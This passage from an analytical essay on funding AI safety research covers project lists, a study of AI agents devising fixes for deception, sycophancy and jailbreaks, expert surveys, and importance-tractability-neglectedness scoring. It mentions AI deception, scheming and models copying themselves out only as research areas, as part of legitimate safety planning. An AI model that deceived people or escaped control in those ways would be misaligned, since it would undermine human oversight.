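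The loss is larger under a Pareto distribution, where a few projects are worth far more than the rest. With an exponent of 2, doubling the value threshold cuts the number of projects that meet it to a quarter. On average, the best of 10 projects is worth 2.84 times the mean and the best of 100 is worth 8.87 times, so a funder choosing from 10 gets 32% of the value of choosing from 100.

The next table shows how the average value of the best project seen changes as the list grows. Each figure is a share of the average value of the best of all 100 projects.

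| Projects seen, of 100 | Values spread evenly from zero to a maximum | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 56% | 32% |
| 20 | 96% | 69% | 45% |
| 50 | 99% | 87% | 71% |

Nobody has measured which column AI safety resembles. The two on the right seem more likely, because a project usually succeeds only if it addresses a serious risk, its method works, and the people who could use the result adopt it. If a project's value is the product of factors like these, the few projects that do well on all of them will be worth far more than the others.

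In the six-option example, missing option E costs the funder 9 of the 24 points, or 37.5%.

Lengthening a short list helps more than lengthening a long one. If project values are exponentially distributed, an eleventh random project raises the expected value of the best one by 1/11 of the mean project value, and a hundredth by only 1/100. These figures also assume that the funder can tell which project is best. A longer list has a greater number of mediocre projects that could look best by luck when estimates are rough, which is how the optimizer's curse arises.

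### Why a real list is not a random sample

A real list may be better than a random one, because people who compile lists throw out ideas that look weak. Suppose they remove the worse half of the 100 projects, and the funder sees 10 of the remaining 50. In the exponential case, the funder gets about 70% instead of 56%. Doubling a random list to 20 projects would give roughly the same improvement.

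But compilers may also throw out the best projects, because an idea looks odd, has no organisation behind it, or is hard to write a paper about. If a list leaves out the ten best projects and includes all the other 90, the funder gets only 44%, which is less than they would expect from ten random projects. Near-copies have a similar effect, since ten projects that are really five pairs are worth no more than five random ones, which also comes to 44%.

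Other funders read the same lists, so a project on a well-known list is more likely to find money elsewhere. Funding it may therefore have little marginal impact, even if the project is excellent.

A funder can therefore learn a lot from what a compiler rejected and why. Dickens says that pushing directly for an international treaty on AI might be one of his top ideas if he knew how to do it. A funder who knows experienced diplomats should reconsider that idea. Arb Research separately lists agendas it knows to be inactive, and some of those may have failed for reasons that no longer apply, such as models that were too weak at the time.

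### Finding what is missing

A funder can compare two lists of projects to estimate roughly how many are missing. The postdoctoral researcher who wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) was sure it left out important topics. A reader who had made a similar list the year before suggested checking where the two differed.

Comparing two lists of projects gives an estimate of how many are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to count wild animals. Suppose one list has 30 projects, another has 20, and 12 appear on both. The first list includes 12 of the second list's 20, or 60%. If it includes 60% of all projects, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 38, so about 12 are missing from both. The estimate assumes the compilers worked independently. In practice they read the same papers and talk to the same people, which increases the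 overlap, so the number missing is probably higher.

One way to find these projects is to start from a good outcome and work backwards. A law that reduces the risk from AI, for example, requires researchers to work out what it should say, someone to draft it, a legislator to sponsor it, and enough votes to pass it. The funder can ask who is working on each step. Dickens found plenty of policy research but could name only three organisations that drafted bills, one of them mostly defunct. Someone who had helped write such legislation told him that few people did this work and that they wished more would.

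The same approach works for technical research. The website for Arb's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists how many agendas address each of a set of core problems. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the difficulty of building an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. A low count is a reason to look more closely at a problem, though researchers may be avoiding it because they don't know how to make progress on it. The counts also cover only the problems in this set, which reflects one view of the field.

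Experts can often name a gap that they have no time to fill. A funder can find these gaps by asking experts what they wish somebody would do, whereas asking which project is best only produces a ranking of familiar ones. Experts will probably notice gaps near their own work most easily, so the funder should ask people in different fields.

Considering each type of person who could act produces other ideas. Dickens's longer list includes projects for courts, whistleblowers, journalists and scientists. He knew of nobody talking to international peace organisations about AI, though he thought they would probably help develop a treaty if they understood why it mattered. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea that leading AI scientists could jointly promise not to build advanced AI, much as biologists agreed in 1975 not to conduct dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

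A funder worried about stolen model weights could do the same with chip makers, cloud providers, insurers and police forces, asking what each could do that it isn't doing now. Many of the answers will be poor. For example, Dickens knew of nobody who was systematically trying to persuade AI company executives to take safety more seriously, but he pointed out that most of these executives already know about the risk of extinction and are building the technology anyway.

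All of this takes time, and work on familiar projects will easily use it up unless the funder reserves some in advance. Dickens found one of his four top projects in a week, and a week is about 8% of a three-month review. A reviewer could spend one week on a field they had planned to skip, and drop it if nothing turned up. A funder could include an open category with its own budget in its call for proposals, so that unusual applications don't compete with familiar ones.

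In the six-option example, a funder might spend 5% of the budget looking for new projects and keep 95% for the grant. If results grow in proportion to money, the search pays for itself when it has at least a 9% chance of finding something as good as option E, because 0.95 × (15 + 0.09 × 9) is about 15, the value of funding advocacy straight away.

### Using AI to lengthen the list

AI systems can now generate and test some kinds of research idea cheaply. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten known failures of AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each training run lasted about 30 minutes, and the resulting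 model was scored on three to five safety tests. The agents used the scores to choose what to try next, and continued for up to 48 hours.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

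Chen and colleagues, two of whom have positions at Anthropic, do not treat this as a direct comparison. Unlike the agents, the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and they may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. The agents' result for each failure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, against an average of about four human ideas.

The difference in numbers could explain the result by itself. If every idea had the same chance of being the best, an agent's idea would win 150 times out of 154, or 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven failures about 83% of the time. So the experiment doesn't show that an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's. That may not matter to a funder who wants a longer list, given the cost. At the rates in the paper, five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, not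 counting the hardware for training, while a researcher who spends the full eight hours on one idea costs $1,200.

However, the agents' list is much less varied than its length suggests. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95% did. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea shared a core mechanism.

Chen and colleagues also started teams from five different human ideas, one per agent, on the problem of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests). They sorted the methods into eight families and measured how evenly the agents used them. Teams with five starting ideas began with a spread equivalent to nearly four equally common families, compared with nearly three for teams with one shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, the spread was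 equivalent to about 1.3 families for every type of team, and the extra ideas had not improved the scores.

The agents could see one another's results, which probably encouraged them to converge on whatever was doing best. A group of people may do the same, so a funder who wants varied suggestions should collect them from each person separately, before anyone sees which ones are popular.

A filter for novelty widened the agents' search. In runs on sycophancy and power seeking, a second AI model rejected any proposal it did not find surprising enough. AI judges rated the winning methods as far more novel than both the earlier winners and the human ideas, and the new methods scored at least as well on the tests the agents were trying to improve on. When another AI system probed the trained models in simulated conversations, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the earlier one,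 but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

The agents also need a test, so they can't work on a failure that nobody can measure yet. People had already decided that sycophancy and jailbreaks were worth fixing, and had built tests for them. Agents like these could give a funder 150 ways to carry out a technical project that is already on the list. Chen and colleagues did not test whether AI can suggest a new problem, or a campaign or organisation that nobody has thought of. Option E could be any of those.

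## Following expert rankings

A funder with a good list of projects still has to compare them. Many people fund whatever experts rank highest. This is deference, which means adopting someone's judgement because of who they are, without checking their reasons. It saves a lot of work, and a newcomer to AI safety will probably choose better this way than by guessing. But an expert ranking can be less reliable than it looks, and even when it is reliable, the experts may have answered a different question from the one the funder faces.

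### A survey of 53 experts

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed rankings of technical AI safety research. It covers 105 research areas in 20 categories, leaving out policy and governance. The team invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written a paper that the team used as an example of work in one of the areas, and 53 answered between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. Each chose the categories they knew about and rated areas within them, which produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

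Respondents scored each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would make severe harm from AI much less likely. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

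O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average importance score by the average tractability score and called the result an area's promise. The maximum is 25. These are the top five, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
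| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The top-ranked area is forecasting which new abilities will appear as developers build larger models. Six of the top ten involve better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds ranked last.

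The survey also has a separate table of areas that scored at least 4 on importance but much lower on tractability:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
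| Security of model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones safely | 4.00 | 3.22 |

(The summary of the survey counts eight such areas, but the table has nine. The area on reasoning is also among the 15 that O'Brien and colleagues recommend most, although they say that list requires a 4 on both questions.)

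Most of these areas concern security. Ten million dollars over two years is a small sum for work such as redesigning the hardware that protects a model's weights, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years. But the respondents rated only the $10 million version, so a funder with $100 million would still have to find out whether the extra money would solve the problem.

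### How firm the order is

Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all answered 5. If one had answered 4, the area's promise would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.83 and its rank from first to third. The same change to the second area's ratings would have moved it down to fifth, with 18.78. Oversight of AI agents had nine raters, so one lower answer would have reduced its promise by only about half a point and left it in fourth.

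Averages of a few ratings vary more than averages of many, so areas with few raters tend to end up at both ends of a ranking by luck. Only eight of the 76 ranked areas had just three importance ratings, yet they include the top two and the bottom three. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference between an average of 5 at the top and 2 at the bottom, but it could easily reorder the top ten. If individual ratings typically miss the average view of all experts by about one point, an average of three ratings typically misses it by about 0.6. For an area with a tractability score of 4.25, an error of 0.6 shifts its promise score by about 2.5, which is more than the 2.1 points between first place and fifth.

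Different people also rated different areas. If researchers who work on evaluations are generous raters and theorists are strict ones, evaluations will rank above theory even if the two fields are equally promising. People may also favour their own field. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that asking everyone to rate areas they knew would make this bias more uniform, so that it would largely cancel out. That works only if researchers in every field favour their own about equally, and nobody can check this because the answers are anonymous.

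They are also encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This seems like weak evidence. People who choose which fields to rate will mostly choose fields they consider worth working on, so nearly all would have found such an area anyway.

Another 29 areas are missing from the ranking because too few people rated them. They include every area in fairness, privacy, accountability and ethics, as well as evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research. A reader who looks only at the ranking might mistake their absence for a low score. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that weren't among the 105.

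An appendix to the survey gives the variance of the scores in each area (roughly, the average squared distance from the mean), which shows how much the raters disagreed. They agreed most about detecting hidden capabilities in models, with a variance of 0.29 among 16 raters, averaged over the two questions. They disagreed most about building AI systems with provable safety properties, with a variance of 2.80 among 12 raters. Feature and circuit analysis, which looks for the parts of a neural network that do particular jobs, had the next highest variance at 2.56, followed by datacentre security at 2.21.

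The 12 raters were divided on the tractability of provably safe systems. Their average score of 3.33 looks like lukewarm approval, but the published figures imply that at most three of them answered 3. Most of the others thought either that $10 million would achieve a great deal or that it would achieve almost nothing, and a funder would want to know why they disagreed.

The top-ranked area is missing from the appendix's list of areas with the strongest agreement, even though its three raters all answered 5. Every area on that list had at least six ratings on each question, so the list seems to exclude areas with few raters. Excluding them from the main ranking too would make it more reliable.

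### What an order leaves out

Suppose experts rank the five listed options from the six-option example in this order: evaluations, security, training, interpretability, advocacy. A funder who follows this ranking gets 8 points from evaluations instead of the 15 that advocacy would have brought.

The funder can't tell from the ranking why the experts disagree with the table. The experts must value some projects differently, because security is worth more than evaluations in both scenarios, and so a different view of when AI will arrive can't be the only reason. They may know that a security project like this one has failed before, in which case the funder should probably listen to them. Or they may all be technical researchers who have never given advocacy much thought.

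The 17 expert interviews mentioned in the last section show how useful the reasons can be. Interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six people in favour and two against. One supporter considered it the only way to rule out deception by an AI system completely. Four people favoured testing models from the outside, and one of them thought this could provide up to 85% of what the field needs. She allowed that interpretability might provide all of it after some breakthroughs, but doubted there was time to wait for them. A funder who expects AI to arrive later than she does could accept the rest of her argument and still fund interpretability.

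The two groups of experts also gave very different priority to the same work. In the survey, feature and circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability, ranked 60th out of 76. A funder who saw only that ranking probably wouldn't guess that experts seriously disagree about this work.

A correct ranking can become wrong when the odds change. If the chance that AI comes soon is 0.6, the right order for the five listed options is advocacy, security, training, evaluations, interpretability. If that chance falls to 0.2, the expected value of advocacy drops from 15 to −5, and that of training rises from 9 to 17. Someone with the full table can quickly work this out, but someone with only the original ranking would keep funding advocacy even though it is now expected to do harm.

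How much better one project is than another also matters, for example when they differ in cost. Suppose security and training each cost half as much as advocacy. The funder could then support both for the price of one advocacy campaign and get 12 + 9 = 21 points instead of 15. If security and training were worth 6 and 5 points, the ranking would be the same but the pair would bring only 11 points, so the funder can't decide from the ranking alone whether to fund the pair.

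Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, provide a real example. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The five most severe risks had average scores of 3.49, 3.49, 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44 out of 5, so their order means very little. The experts' average probability that each would cause a catastrophe within five years varied much more, from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. (A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.)

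The experts answered once on the assumption that nobody takes new measures against these risks, and again on the assumption that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
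| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation and competitive dynamics are close together in the middle column but far apart in the last one. Without new measures, environmental harm isn't among the five most severe risks, but with them its chance of catastrophe is 12%, level with the highest. A funder who expects governments to act should therefore set different priorities from one who does not. Saeri and colleagues point out that they asked about the size of risks, not which remedies would work, so a funder can't tell from their figures where the next dollar would do the most good.

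An expert ranking may also suit the reader badly, because the order can depend on the criterion. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank work on AI security both by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI developers came first for importance, and a shared library of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. Only two of the six most cost-effective areas were among the ten most important.

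The 2025 survey was about $10 million of extra funding, as things stood before March 2025. Coefficient Giving issued a call for proposals on improving evaluations of AI capabilities the following month, and such calls reduce the value of further funding. Individual researchers also have to consider their own skills. A good cryptographer may well contribute more to weight security, ranked 31st, than to anything in the top five.

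### How well experts predict results

Nobody has a record of which AI safety projects prevented a catastrophe, so researchers have tested expert judgement on easier questions. Some of the best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which has twice sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran and describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

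Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on 882 papers in 2021 and found much the same. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% that random decisions would have produced. They agreed far less about which papers were best. One committee picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common. A funder who can afford only the top few projects faces a similar problem, because the reviewers' choices were most arbitrary at the top.

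Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the differences between review scores came from. They divided each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. If experts who rate research areas are about as noisy, the share of the differences between average scores that reflects a shared view is:

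**Share = 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.51/n)**

Here n is the number of raters, and 1.51 is the sum of the variances of generosity and personal opinion. The share is 46% for one rater, 72% for three and 88% for nine. Three raters are much better than one, but a funder with a close decision should try to find more.

Reviewers can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. However, accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect, and citations are only a rough sign of influence. Still, a funder could reasonably use expert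 scores to discard the weakest applications, then look more closely at the rest instead of trusting the order at the top.

Those reviewers judged finished papers, whereas funders have to judge plans. In a study closer to a funder's task, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and others by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the researchers carried them out. Scores for the language model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), their average score for effectiveness fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the average for the experts' ideas fell from 4.83 to 4.78. The reviewers' initial preference for the language model's ideas disappeared once they saw results.

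The average overall score fell by 0.63 for the experts' own ideas and by 1.98 for the language model's. This suggests that reviewers are easily impressed by ideas that sound good, especially by the kind of polished proposal an AI system can write. But the smaller drop for the human ideas doesn't mean that reviewers had ranked them correctly, since they could have overrated half of them and underrated the rest.

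Language models may also help to predict which ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared 25 human experts with a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the researchers trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas. The experts and the system had to judge which of two ideas, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a large margin. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time. o3, a more advanced OpenAI model without this training, did no better than chance.

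A funder who chooses between two ideas at random picks the better one half the time. A system that is right 64.4% of the time would therefore give the funder about 29% of the possible improvement over random choice, and one that is right 77% of the time would give 54%. These figures assume that the system is equally likely to make a mistake whether the difference between two ideas is large or small. If it mostly makes mistakes when the ideas are nearly equal, the funder gains more.

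*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach with a large set of idea pairs drawn from public leaderboards. Both projects predict benchmark scores, which could help someone choose between two defences against jailbreaks but offer no evidence about whether to fund work on a defence or on a law.

### When to defer

A small donor has little time to check experts' judgments, and even a funder who has the time may gain little from doing so. Suppose an expert's estimate of a project's value is typically off by 3 points, the funder's own estimate is typically off by 6, and their errors are unrelated. The best weighted average of the two gives the expert's estimate four-fifths of the weight and is typically off by 2.7 points, which is only about a tenth less than the error of the expert's estimate alone.

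The case for deferring to experts is good on technical questions, such as whether a method of detecting deception is likely to work. It is much weaker where experts know no more than the funder does, for example about how the funder's other grants are going. Expertise in AI also doesn't guarantee good forecasts of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

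Deference becomes a problem when many people do it without saying so, because a funder cannot tell copied judgements from independent ones. Suppose three experts each have a 70% chance of correctly identifying the better of two equally plausible projects. When all three choose the same project, the chance that they are right is 93% if they judged independently, but only 70% if two of them copied the third.

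Experts who share sources can make the same mistakes without copying anyone. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, a group of n experts is worth as much as this many independent ones:

**Equivalent number of independent experts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

If the correlation between experts is 0.3 (an invented figure), ten experts provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and 53 provide as much as 3.2. No number of experts would provide more than about 3.3. A funder would do better with a few people who have different training and sources, even if each knows somewhat less.

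Published lists of priorities also share sources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) combines proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other frameworks. Conference participants then revised these proposals over several rounds to find points of broad agreement. A funder who finds the same priority in both documents may therefore be counting one judgement twice. The process is good for identifying work that few experts would object to, but it would probably filter out an unpopular idea that happened to be right.

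The way organisers run a meeting can have a similar effect. If they invite people who already share a general outlook, send them essays by its best-known supporters, and then poll them, the poll may well measure how persuasive the essays were. A funder who reads the results should find out who was invited and what they read before the poll.

Experts can also have a financial interest in the answer. In the security ranking by Gekker and colleagues, the second most cost-effective area was writing specifications for high-quality attack testing of AI systems. Three of the contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. They disclosed this, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The recommendation may be sound, since people who sell a service often understand best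 why others need it, but a funder should also ask someone who has no financial interest in the answer.

Experts can make copying easier to detect by giving one answer based only on evidence they have examined themselves and another that also takes everyone else's views into account. The second answer is usually the better guide for someone who can ask only one expert. The first is better for someone combining many experts' answers, because using the second would count the views of the field's most influential people several times.

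### Asking for estimates, reasons and dissent

A funder who can question experts directly should ask for more than a ranking. The study by Saeri and colleagues is a good model. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. For each risk in each scenario, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm and could explain their reasoning. In later rounds they saw charts of all the answers, along with the unsigned explanations. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

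A funder could use the same approach to compare projects, with a handful of experts and a few emails. It would be useful to ask each of them:

- how much the project would achieve if AI comes soon, and how much if it comes later, with a low, a middle and a high figure for each
- how likely they think each scenario is
- what evidence they are relying on, and whether they have checked it themselves
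- how the project could do harm
- which project on the list they would least like to see funded, and why
- whether they or their employer would benefit from the grant

Asking experts for their scenario probabilities separately helps to locate a disagreement. Suppose two experts both accept the table's values for advocacy and security, but one puts the chance of "soon" at 0.3 and the other at 0.8. The first expects 0 points from advocacy (0.3 × 35 − 0.7 × 15) and ranks security higher. The second expects 25 points from advocacy and ranks it first. Averaging their rankings gives a tie, even though they agree on what each project is worth in each scenario. A funder who puts the chance of "soon" at 0.6 can apply that to the experts' shared values and choose advocacy, which scores 15 points to security's 12.

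Now suppose a third expert thinks advocacy would achieve only 15 points, instead of 35, if AI comes soon. At a 0.6 chance of "soon", advocacy's expected value falls to 3. The funder then needs to know the expert's reasons. If the expert has watched a similar campaign fail, that is evidence about this one, but the funder can give the estimate less weight if it comes only from a general feeling that campaigns don't work.

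The questions put to experts need careful wording. In the interviews with 17 experts, the interviewer asked them to imagine that AI safety work had prevented a catastrophe and to say what had made the difference. One expert objected that this invites risky plans, since a plan that works once in a thousand attempts and backfires the rest of the time would still be a valid answer. The interviewer agreed, but had only one interview left. Saeri and colleagues described practical measures only briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have pictured quite different policies. A funder should ask about failure as well as success, and define vague terms such as "soon", ideally with a date.

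Rankings have an advantage over estimates. If an expert exaggerates the value of every project by the same proportion, the order stays correct even though every figure is wrong. Some people are also much better at saying which of two projects they prefer than at putting a number on either. A funder can ask experts for rankings and estimates, then go back to any expert whose ranking doesn't match their figures. The mismatch may come from a slip, or from something the expert considered but left out of the numbers.

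The funder should collect the first answers before the experts talk to one another, and keep them. If everyone moves towards the same view in the next round, the experts' explanations will help to show whether they learned something new or just followed the majority. The funder should also record any disagreement that remains. One expert's specific reason to think that a project could do harm may matter more than nine good scores. A respondent to the 2025 survey warned that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could also help developers build more dangerous models, but the area's score of 21.25 does not reflect that warning.

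Experts can also make predictions that the funder can later check, such as whether a project will have a working prototype within a year. After a few rounds of grants, the funder will know whose predictions tend to come true and can rely more on those experts for similar questions. They may not be as good at judging how a prototype will affect the risk of extinction.

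## Scoring areas by importance, tractability and neglectedness

A funder can first choose a problem area, such as the security of model weights, and then look for projects only in that area. People in effective altruism usually choose areas by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours uses a version in which multiplying the three factors gives the good done by an extra dollar.

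### Three ratios that multiply

Each factor is a ratio:

- **Importance = good done / share of the problem solved**
- **Tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources**
- **Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar**

Multiplying the three factors cancels "share of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar, which is marginal impact. Suppose that solving a problem entirely is worth 100 points, that 1% more money would solve 0.14% of it, and that it now receives $200 million. An extra $1 million is a 0.5% increase, so it solves about 0.07% of the problem and does 0.07 points of good.

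Neglectedness here means one divided by current spending. It matters because people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first, so each further dollar usually achieves less. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem.

If R is current spending, the share solved under this assumption is a constant plus k × ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of that curve is k/R. Multiplying the slope by the importance I gives:

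**Value of an extra dollar = I × k / R**

Here k is the tractability, which stays the same however much people spend. If each doubling of spending solves 10% of the problem, k is about 0.14.

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa (2022) defends the logarithmic assumption for problems whose difficulty is unknown. When nobody knows whether a problem needs a million dollars or a billion, each doubling of spending is about equally likely to solve it. Kwa also points to mathematics, where the number of researchers has grown roughly exponentially while the percentage of open conjectures they prove each year has stayed roughly constant. Someone who knows how a particular problem works should use that knowledge instead of the assumption.

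### How the order can reverse

Suppose area X has an importance of 100 and receives $200 million, while area Y has an importance of 10 and receives $5 million. If k is the same for both, the funder only has to compare I/R, which is 100/200 = 0.5 for X and 10/5 = 2 for Y. The next dollar therefore does four times as much good in Y, although X is ten times as important.

Y's advantage shrinks as its funding grows. Once Y has received another $15 million, its ratio is 10/20 = 0.5, the same as X's. After that, the funder should put ten dollars into X for every dollar in Y. A funder who must give a whole grant to one area may therefore do better with X if the grant is large. The table assumes that each doubling solves 10% of a problem. The last column also assumes that work on Y achieves nothing until total spending there reaches $50 million.

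| Size of grant | Points in X | Points in Y | Points in Y with a $50 million minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0 |
| $10 million | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| $45 million | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| $100 million | 5.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Given the minimum cost, a funder with $10 million should choose X, even though Y looks four times better on the three factors. A reader of Kwa's essay gave COVID vaccines as a real example. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have brought no appreciable chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have brought an appreciable chance.

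An early grant can still be worth making if it attracts more money. In the example, a $10 million grant to Y is better than one to X if it raises the chance that others supply the missing $35 million by at least 21 percentage points, because 0.21 × 3.3 is about 0.7. This calculation leaves out what the others would otherwise have done with their money, so the true threshold is higher.

### How much tractability can vary

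Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, and people sometimes use it to dismiss large differences in the other two. Kwa imagines someone who accepts that one cause is 300 times larger than another but replies that it might also be 100 times less tractable, which Kwa thinks is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that, since humanity would surely have a better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony with 1,000 times the effort. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be more or less solved by one doubling, and such opportunities rarely last if they are also large and neglected. Most problems worth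 considering therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling, a hundredfold range.

If that is right, a funder can learn more from importance and neglectedness, which vary far more. But the argument fails in three kinds of case:

- Returns are far from logarithmic. Clearing a pile of rubbish costs about the same per bag from start to finish, so it doesn't matter how much someone has already spent.
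- The problem may have no solution. Nobody knows whether the laws of physics allow teleportation.
- Nobody has a plan of attack, so more money would buy nothing useful yet.

Another reader of the essay noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, reportedly saw no promising way to attack the core problem. If MIRI was right, alignment research could be far less tractable than Kwa's range implies. A funder who disagrees should be able to name a promising plan, since the range alone is not evidence that one exists.

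Extreme neglect can be a warning, because there may be no one to fund. One commenter looked into grants for adapting to extreme heat and could not find any organisations working on it.

### Does neglectedness deserve its own factor?

Critics object that neglectedness is already part of tractability. If tractability means the share of a problem that an extra dollar would solve, then importance times tractability already gives the value of that dollar. Current spending is only one influence on tractability. Political opposition and the need for many people to coordinate also affect it, yet neither gets its own factor. The redundancy is less obvious with the three ratios but still there, since anyone who knows all three already knows how much good an extra dollar does.

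Supporters reply that the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Most people could not say how much good $1,000 does in technical AI safety, but they may have some idea of how good it would be to solve the problem, how much doubling the field would help, and how much money the field has. The critics doubt that the effect of a doubling is any easier to estimate than the effect of a given sum.

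Which side is right depends on what the funder knows. Spending is the only one of the three factors that a funder can look up, and it is useful when there is little other evidence. Once the funder has direct evidence about a grant, spending adds little. In the six-option example, security is worth 12 points and training 9, and learning that training receives less money would make no difference.

The critics also propose a way to use spending without counting it twice. The funder first ranks areas by importance divided by spending. The funder then judges how tractable each area would be if all had the same funding, considering opposition, incentives and the need for coordination, and changes the order if the differences are large enough. In the example, X would have to be more than four times as tractable as Y for the order to change. This method often leaves the order unclear, which is appropriate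 when little is known.

A related complaint is that people give neglectedness too much weight. A contributor to the forum page *Cause prioritization* wrote, with deliberate exaggeration, that the concept "has been a disaster for EA" (effective altruism). The contributor argued mainly that much of the money in a crowded field goes to ineffective work, so good projects can remain unfunded. For example, the world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Coefficient Giving found work on protein design that went on to win a Nobel Prize. The contributor accepts that neglectedness may help someone scan thousands of possible areas, which seems the right use for it. A funder who rejects a specific, well-supported project because its field is crowded is relying on a rough guess over better evidence.

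Returns may not diminish when a project produces value only once it is finished. If a safety method protects nobody until researchers complete it, the last million dollars spent on it matters as much as the first, and a half-funded project may be a better choice than a new one.

### Where one area ends and another begins

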